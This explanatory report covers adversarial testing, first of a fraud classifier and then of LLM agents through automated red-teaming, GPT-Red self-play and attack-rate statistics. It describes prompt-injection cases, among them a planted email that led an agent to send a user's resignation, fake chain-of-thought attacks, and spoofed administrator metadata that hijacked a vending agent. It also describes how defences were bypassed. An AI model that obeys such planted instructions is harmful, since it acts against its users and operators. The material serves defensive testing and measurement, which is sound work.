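
A realistic test also has to respect the structure of the data. For example, an order has one payment method, not 60% of one and 40% of another. Some features are calculated from others, as *TabularBench* (2024) points out, and an attacker may not know that these calculated features exist. Of the 53 studies reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), only 13 accounted for all three kinds of limit: which features an attacker can change, which values are valid, and how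 features depend on one another.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by attacking the same neural networks in three ways. The simplest attack changed records without limits and discarded the invalid ones afterwards. The second repaired each record after every step, for instance by recalculating a loan's instalment from its amount, interest rate and term. The third, the most realistic, also froze fields the attacker could not control, such as credit-bureau records. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the model's prediction.

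| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired at every step | Records repaired and some fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who only discarded invalid records would have thought the loan model almost safe. Freezing fields raised the number of successful attacks on that model, apparently because it prevented changes that broke other rules. On the online payments model, it removed nearly all successful attacks, because the model relied mainly on fields that customers cannot alter. This is encouraging for the shop only if attackers cannot control the frozen fields. Account age may not qualify, because a thief who cannot make an account older may be able to buy an old one.

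The counts also overstate what a fraudster would gain. The program pushes each record away from its true label, so some of the 2,832 may be good loans that it made look bad.

Silva and colleagues show how invalid changes can distort the results of a robustness test. With no limits on its changes, the HopSkipJump attack altered 82% of an intrusion detector's predictions, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 in fields that can hold only 0 or 1. A version that respected the format altered 43%. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 100 and discounts unrealistic records. The detector scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case against attacks suited to tables. It scored 83 and 73 against attacks designed for images, so a tester who used only those would probably have approved it. Even the attacks suited to tables ensured only that the altered records had a permissible form. An intruder who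 switched a connection to another protocol, as the format allows, might no longer be able to carry out the intrusion.

### Tests for copying and for leaks of training data

To test for model extraction, a program sends the model a fixed number of queries, trains a copy on the outputs and measures how often the two agree on new inputs. Overall agreement can be misleading because, if the shop's classifier accepts 97% of orders, a useless copy that accepts everything will agree with it 97% of the time. The shop should also measure agreement separately on orders that the classifier holds back, and check how many evasions found on the copy work on the original.

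In a membership inference test, an attack program tries to distinguish records in the training set from similar records outside it. It uses the model's answers, since models are often more confident about records they were trained on. A common measure is the probability that the program ranks a random training record above a random outside one, where 0.5 means guessing. This average can be close to 0.5 even when the program reliably identifies some individuals. A program that identifies 20 of 1,000 customers with certainty and guesses about the rest scores only 0.51, so the tester should also report how many people it identifies with almost no false alarms.

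A model inversion test measures how closely the program can reconstruct a hidden feature. The tester needs a baseline here too, because anyone who knows the shop's usual customers can guess some features without querying the model.

### The toolkits and their upkeep

Engineers rarely write these attacks themselves. CleverHans, one of the earliest toolkits, gave researchers standard versions of attacks on image classifiers. IBM's researchers followed with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes it as covering decision trees and tabular data as well as neural networks. ART also includes poisoning, extraction and inference attacks.

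In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool its own red team had used (Redmondmag, *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems*, 2021). Microsoft's *Counterfit* page describes it as an automation layer that runs several existing toolkits through one set of commands. It comes with a credit-fraud model to practise on. One of its attacks uses the search for evasions to test whether a record was in the model's training data, by measuring how far the record must be altered before the model's decision changes.

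Few of these toolkits are actively maintained. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 and found that only five had received a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. They estimated that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years. CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub. Its last change was in April 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of March 2025, Counterfit had not changed since October 2023.

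ART is in better shape but has a serious security flaw. As of June 2026, its latest release was version 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which counted about 28,000 downloads in a month. In that version, a malicious model file can run code on the tester's machine when one of ART's components loads it for a robustness test, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026). New tools such as Silva and colleagues' AURORA and Talluri's Auto-ART appeared in 2026, but it is too early to know how well they will be maintained. The shop would do best to choose a tool that supports its kind of model, check for recent fixes, and run it on a machine without access to customer data or the live classifier.

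### Attacks as part of each release

If the shop runs these attacks in its release pipeline, as Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed, it would run them after each monthly retraining and after any change to the features or to the score above which it holds orders. The pipeline would take 1,000 known fraudulent orders that the new model catches and allow the attack program 500 queries on each, which would take a little over eight minutes at a millisecond per query. The program should have access to the model's scores, although customers do not, so that the result does not depend on keeping them secret.

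The shop also needs a pass threshold that reflects a thief's costs. It might reject a model if more than 5% of the orders get past it after changes that cost the thief less than $20, or if the new model does clearly worse than the current one. With 1,000 orders, chance alone can move a measured rate of 5% by about 1.4 percentage points either way. Several of the attacks are random searches, so the pipeline should repeat them and use the worst result.

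A regression set holds every altered order that has fooled an earlier model, plus real frauds that the shop discovered through disputes. Running a retrained model on this set takes seconds and shows whether an old weakness has returned. Engineers still need to search for new attacks, because retraining moves the model's decision boundary and may create weaknesses elsewhere. Engineers who train a model on some of these orders should test it on others.

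If the new model fails, the pipeline keeps the current one in service and saves the successful attacks. An engineer can then remove a feature that attackers can manipulate too easily, retrain the model on altered orders or add a rule at the checkout. Sometimes the shop will need to release the new model anyway, perhaps because the current one misses a new kind of fraud. A named person should approve the exception and set a date for fixing the model.

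Larger models may need a faster first stage of testing. Talluri's Auto-ART uses a screening measure about 30 times faster than a full attack and writes its results in a format that release pipelines can read. Researchers validated the measure only on one family of image networks, so the shop could not rely on it for decision trees.

### What happens when defences meet

The best-supported repair after a failed test is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Zeng and colleagues measured how well their models ranked the rare bad records above the good ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under attack, adversarial training raised the loan model's score from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the undefended model's score without an attack. It also helped on both sets of payments in the table. The test favoured this defence because the training examples came from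 the same attack. Clipping extreme values before they reach the model had no effect on the loan model's score and lowered the scores on both sets of payments.

A company that also wants to protect its training data has to combine defences, which can interfere with each other. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences and were able to test 11 of them in a common setup on small images, in more than 700 combinations. Eight of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier work conflicted, meaning that at least one measure got worse by more than a set margin. Adversarial training conflicted with differential privacy and with watermarks, which are hidden marks that let an owner recognise a stolen model. Filtering out suspicious training data before adversarial training improved both defences.

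The order of the defences also mattered. Applying data filtering and watermarking in the opposite order changed watermark detection by more than 5%, perhaps because a filter that runs second discards the odd examples that carry the mark. Sharma and colleagues excluded defences for tabular data, so the shop cannot use these results to predict which pairs will conflict in a fraud classifier. It has to rerun all its tests whenever it adds a defence.

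### Attacks outside the tests

It is unclear how closely the weaknesses found in tests match those that criminals exploit. Talluri's review found no studies that tracked attacks on deployed models as they happened. The phishers' cropping and blurring of images resembled Counterfit's simple image edits more than a gradient attack. Most of these tests would miss a thief who splits one purchase into several small orders, because the program alters one record at a time. The shop could write its own test that splits orders, using patterns from past frauds.

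Backdoors are harder to test for. Suppose a dishonest contractor has planted a three-word trigger for the gift message. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible phrases, and a program that tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to go through them. A gradient or a score helps only if the model reacts to part of the phrase, and a model with a well-made backdoor may not.

ART can also check for poisoned training data instead of looking for the trigger. It records a neural network's internal activity on each training example and groups similar patterns, since poisoned examples tend to form their own group. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* reports good results on known backdoor attacks, but these are little evidence of how well the method would work on new ones. The method also needs the training data and a neural network, so it cannot help with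 a model file from a stranger or a classifier made of decision trees. In the contractor's case, the shop could more simply recreate the labels from its own records of disputed payments and compare them with the contractor's. This would expose the false labels even if nobody knew the phrase.

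## Automated attacks on language models and agents

The attacks on the shop's fraud classifier change a few numbers in an order, but an attack on its support assistant is text, and the attacker can write anything. Researchers have adapted gradient methods to text, usually by searching for a string of words or characters to add to a request. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods often need the model's parameters and many queries, and that the results transfer poorly to other models. Most automated testing now uses a second language model, which writes an attack and repeatedly revises it based on how it failed.

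### The attack loop

Suppose the shop is testing whether an email can trigger a refund for goods that nobody has returned. An attacking model writes an email. The target, a copy of the assistant connected to imitation payment software, reads the email and acts on it. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacking model uses the record of the run to write a new email. This repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

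Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, split the revision into criticism and proposal. For a task q and an attack x_k, they write the loop as

τ_k = Exec(q, x_k), y_k = J(q, τ_k)

c_k = C(τ_k), x_(k+1) = P(x_k, c_k).

Here τ_k is everything the target did on attempt k, including its tool calls, and y_k is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. After a failure, the critic C explains what stopped the attack and the proposer P writes the next one. The tester resets the target before each attempt.

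For the shop, the best judge is a rule that checks the simulated payment records for an unearned refund. A model that read only the assistant's replies could mistake a promised refund for an issued one, which would distort the measured success rate.

### Scanners, frameworks and trained attackers

The open-source scanner garak can test a model without revising its attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes garak's two main parts. Probes send prompts meant to cause a particular kind of bad behaviour, and detectors check the response for it, often by matching patterns in the text. A detector can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected way, or mistake an unusual refusal for a success.

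A scan is easy to repeat, so the shop could run one after every change to the assistant. But developers can train a model on known attacks until the scan finds nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes scores for resisting known injections in connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, the maximum. OpenAI also trained its own attacker and found that new attacks could still break GPT-5.5. The company has since retired the known-injection test.

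PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024, is a framework for running the whole attack loop. An engineer connects the target to a model that writes attacks and a scorer that judges the responses. PyRIT then passes messages between them and stores the results. It can also translate or encode each attack, or spread one over a long conversation. The results depend heavily on the attacking model, and an ordinary model may write weak attacks or refuse to write any.

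Some developers therefore train the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's results and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring results more likely.

### Finding and patching attacks on a browser agent

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to test ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The attacker sent a draft prompt injection to a simulator, which ran the agent as if it had come across the text and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise the draft several times before submitting it.

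One attack began with an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks steered the agent through dozens of steps or more. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked, released the new version to all Atlas users by December 2025 and strengthened the safeguards around it. Records of successful attacks also revealed weaknesses in the monitoring and in the agent's standing instructions. The company can use techniques from real attacks in the same process. It gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is unclear how much harder the agent became to hijack. OpenAI compares prompt injection to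 scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The company considers its access to the agent's private reasoning an advantage over outside attackers, and experiments by Kang and colleagues support this. Kang's team attacked agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 in simulated telecoms, office, customer-record and coding tasks, using the same underlying model for every role.

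| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Share of tasks in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | Separate attacker | 57.3% |
| The target | Separate attacker | 63.2% |
| The target | The target | 46.2% |

The target could explain its own behaviour better than a separate critic because it still had the whole run in its context. In a further test, removing the target's reasoning from that context lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the target was poor at writing attacks on itself, partly because it refused in 47.8% of tasks. Refusals do not explain the whole drop in success rate, since one GPT-5.1 agent refused only 3.6% of tasks but its success rate on openly malicious requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. This suggests that the attacks it wrote were weak.

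The shop could use this in its own tests by asking the assistant why it ignored an email and passing the answer to a separate attacking model. The live assistant should not tell strangers why it rejected their instructions, because an attacker could use the answer in the same way.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a more powerful attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. The company uses GPT-Red only internally.

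Wallace and colleagues limited GPT-Red to what a realistic attacker could do. It can change one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the one holding the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that the attack will alter or replace. It can query the defending model a limited number of times but cannot read its parameters. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did and often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text, which is more feedback than most outsiders would have.

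GPT-Red can also write code that tests many versions of an attack at once. In an experiment with a different attacking model, revising one attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries for unrelated attempts.

GPT-Red and its defenders learn together, a method called self-play. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as research on the web, and one of several defending models.
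2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack must achieve, for example sending a password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen point and lets the defender carry on from there.
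6. It works out a reward for each side.
7. It adjusts both models' parameters.

The validity check is needed because a model trained for reward will exploit loopholes if it can. Without the check, GPT-Red could succeed by altering parts of the task that no real attacker controls, such as the format of the search tool. Ordinary code and language models both do the checking, and they may also enforce a maximum length or a required format. In separate exercises on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help that a model normally refuses, the program rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a translation.

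GPT-Red earns its reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender must both ignore the malicious instruction and finish the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could do well by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments, an attacker trained against one defender often repeated a narrow set of tricks. Training against several defenders made it look for the weaknesses of each. Its methods also became subtler. At first it told the defender to ignore earlier instructions. Later it imitated the defender's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), so that the defender mistook the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain-of-thought attack.

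### Comparison with human attackers

In a public challenge in late 2025, people tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. Wallace and colleagues recreated the challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human ones. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI (2026) reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red*, that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

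Some of this advantage came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. The challenge also set the scenarios and goals in advance, which left people little room to devise an entirely new kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it has not tried.

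GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. Its message included false metadata that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. The email with a false claim that a manager has approved a refund uses the same trick, and ordinary code that verified the sender could have stopped both. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and was testing new safeguards in July.

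In another trial, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna). It had used earlier versions of the attacker to help train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

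To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it had not seen in training, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user types the hostile instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Indirect injections, which arrive through web pages, files or tools, remained harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attempts succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the flagship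 and most capable of the three, was therefore not the most resistant.

A model can also look robust because it refuses more requests or does less. OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 and concluded from tests for excessive refusals that the model was resisting malicious instructions rather than refusing legitimate work.

These percentages do not give the chance that an attacker will breach a real product. The indirect tests left out safeguards outside the model, so the rates are too high for a well-protected product. But a real attacker can try many times. The Decoder points out that a rate of about 3.8% lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

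Few developers have published attack success rates for repeated attempts. Of three developers that VentureBeat compared in early 2026, only one did, for between 1 and 200 attempts. Superalign reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. If every attempt on the graphical interface had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate within 200 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some scenarios there must have been much harder to attack than others.

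### The risk of training against one's own attacker

A developer that trains a model against its own attacker may mainly teach the model to beat that attacker. OpenAI continued the training against automated attacks with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results against OpenAI's own attacker and against attacks collected by Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and runs public attack competitions. The table shows the results for indirect injection.

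| Source of attacks | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own attacker | Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The two measures are not directly comparable. If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's figures convert roughly to success rates of 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall by a factor of about 3.5 between the two models. The success rate of OpenAI's own attacks fell by a factor of 18. The tasks also differed, so training on familiar attacks may not explain the whole gap. Still, Astra improved most against the kind of attacker it had trained with, and Gray Swan tested it with its safeguards on.

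Testing with old attacks written by people can be just as misleading. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 challenge, including one that was judged successful until inspectors corrected the verdict. Yet with Gray Swan's collection from the first half of 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 27.0% chance of succeeding against Sol. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because the human attacks that Wallace and colleagues reran all involved tool calls, whereas Gray Swan's collection also covered coding and computer use.

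Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some attackers out of training. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests on Astra, an attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts. Outside testers may use methods on which the developer's attacker has had little training. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the attack over several messages. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on such attacks. They also warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks can remain vulnerable to adaptive ones, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

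### Transfer to new goals and new models

An attacker is more useful to defenders if it can pursue goals it was not trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia tried to build one from Qwen3-8B, a small public model. A larger model turned a plain description of each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

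The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on goals from its training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, where garak's detectors were the judges. The change of judge explains part of this difference, because a detector may miss a real success. Some prompts had also drifted so far from the original goal that the detectors could not register any successes. But success on some new goals peaked early in training and then fell, a sign that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

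Attacks can also transfer from one target to another. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) developed jailbreaks on six small public models and tried them on larger ones. The 820 prompts rated most effective drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Both targets date from 2024, and newer models may resist better. Even partial transfer would help a thief who practises on the public model behind the shop's assistant.

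### Costs and benefits for defenders

Most companies lack the computing resources to run the largest testing programmes. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks that would work across many harmful requests to GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. Diao and colleagues reduced the number of test runs by training a small model to predict which prompts would work, instead of running every candidate on every target.

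The shop has a narrower problem and needs only a modest budget. It could take 20 goals from its threat model, such as an unearned refund or another customer's address, and allow 50 attempts at each. At an assumed ten cents per attempt, the 1,000 attempts would cost $100, while the shop expects to lose $9,600 a year to hidden instructions in emails. It could not use GPT-Red, but the results for GPT-5.5 suggest that a general-purpose model can attack well if it can query the target. Building the imitation systems would probably cost more than running the attacks.

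A successful attack helps the shop more if it leads to a repair outside the model, such as checking refunds against returned goods. Fine-tuning the assistant on the attack may stop similar emails but not differently worded ones. After adding the check, the shop should rerun the attack and also let the attacking model look for ways around the check, such as persuading the assistant to mark goods as returned.

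## What an automated test result does and does not show

Suppose the shop sends its support assistant 1,000 test emails, 50 for each of 20 attack goals, and ten of them succeed. The attack success rate is 1% if the shop counts attempts. If all ten successes were for the same goal, the rate is 5% when the shop counts goals instead. The shop cannot compare either figure with another company's unless it knows how that company counted. It also needs further assumptions to predict how many real attacks will succeed.

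### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial is used to estimate survival among future patients. They define what the rate estimates with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which behaviour counts as a success. The goal distribution gives the probability of each goal an attacker might pursue. The conditions cover everything else, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets.

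For the shop, a success might be a refund for unreturned goods. The distribution might give refunds a weight of 70% and obtaining customers' addresses 10%, and divide the remaining 20% among other goals. The conditions might allow an attacker to send 50 emails and read the replies. The test itself uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of goals in place of the distribution.

Comparing two rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means the two rates estimate comparable things. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack it, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means the judge and the list of goals match the definitions in the threat model.

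Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps, had poor validity. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would have scored as completely unsafe in that category.

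### One attempt or many

An earlier study of Llama 2 13B reported success rates of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for an established attack that adds a string of characters to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure is based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed 98% of the time.

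The benefit of repetition depends on how the successes are spread over the goals. If every goal has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the share of goals an attacker achieves within 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634,

or about 63%. If 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the share is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. A test with one attempt per goal gives 1% in both cases. For the shop, the first pattern means that a patient thief will probably get a refund. The second points to a particular weakness that an engineer may be able to find and fix.

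Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings, collecting 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero, and a small chance is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

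Llama 2 7B received 160 unmodified prompts, 50 times each, under a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each, the best method reached 88% on this model and many of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it works better than repeating unmodified prompts.

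Competitions with human attackers raise the same problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. Every model failed at least once, so the rate measured by model is 100%.

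Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding. In coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within 100, according to figures from the model's developer cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% within 100, so these results, like those for Claude Opus 4.6, fall between the two patterns above.

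### When no attack succeeds

If the shop makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

0.99^300 = 0.049,

or just under 5%. The shop can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, as in the audit of 300 random orders. A convenient approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so the shop would need about 3,000 failures to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A limit of 1% is not very reassuring when a thief can send 100 emails.

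The shop's 1,000 test emails are also far from independent. There are 50 for each of 20 goals, and an attacking model usually writes each email by revising the last. If the emails for one goal tend to succeed or fail together, the shop has closer to 20 independent results than 1,000. Even if the shop drew the 20 goals at random and the attacker achieved none of them, this attacker could still be able to achieve up to 14% of such goals. Only testing more goals would lower that limit.

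### Errors by the judge

Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. On average, the reported rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α).

For a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, a true rate of 2% becomes

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067,

or 6.7%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would catch 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly flag 49 failures, so nearly three quarters of the reported successes would be false. If the shop then halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to about 5.9%. The shop can correct for this by having staff check random samples of both flagged and unflagged attempts, estimating t and f, and solving the equation for α.

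Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. With 50 attempts per goal and independent errors, this judge would report success on 92% of goals even if every attack failed.

A judge can also distort a comparison between systems if it makes different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more real successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

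*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge models' errors in assessing jailbreaks, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Four widely used judge models did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered prompts and keeps the most harmful-looking response had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

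The test was harder than ordinary use because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that most judges recognise easily. The results therefore do not measure a judge's accuracy over a whole test, but they show that a flagged response is weak evidence until a person has read it.

The shop's rule-based judge for refunds largely avoids this problem. Misleading advice about the refund policy is harder to judge, and the shop would need a model or a person to do it.

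### Defences against attackers who adapt

A test can have enough attempts and a perfect judge and still use the wrong attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program. Nasr's team used adaptive attacks tailored to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

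Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks against RPO succeeded 98% of the time. Another three defences, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, retrain the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%, and they succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

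Four defences add a separate detector that screens text for attacks. Two of them, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the detector fails. It missed almost no attacks in its original tests, but the adaptive attack got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls, since those probably came from the untrusted text.

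Nasr and colleagues reported results for seven of the defences, with several models, on simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The fixed attack was a single standard template. The adaptive attack was a search program that used a language model to revise its attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Users' tasks completed by Gemini |
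|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

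The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a vendor who used it to test a product on that model would have reported a perfect score even if the product did nothing. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but it also roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

The fixed and adaptive columns are not strictly comparable, because the fixed attack gets one attempt and the adaptive attack gets up to 800. However, repetition does not explain most of the gap for Gemini. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 46 queries. The search program also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which an outside attacker might not see.

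Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it attacked. That compares many people with one run of a program. Of the three individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. The success rate per submission was much lower, at 1.1% and 2.4% for the two versions of GPT-5 protected by MELON. Automated attackers have since improved, and GPT-Red did far better than people in a recreated challenge.

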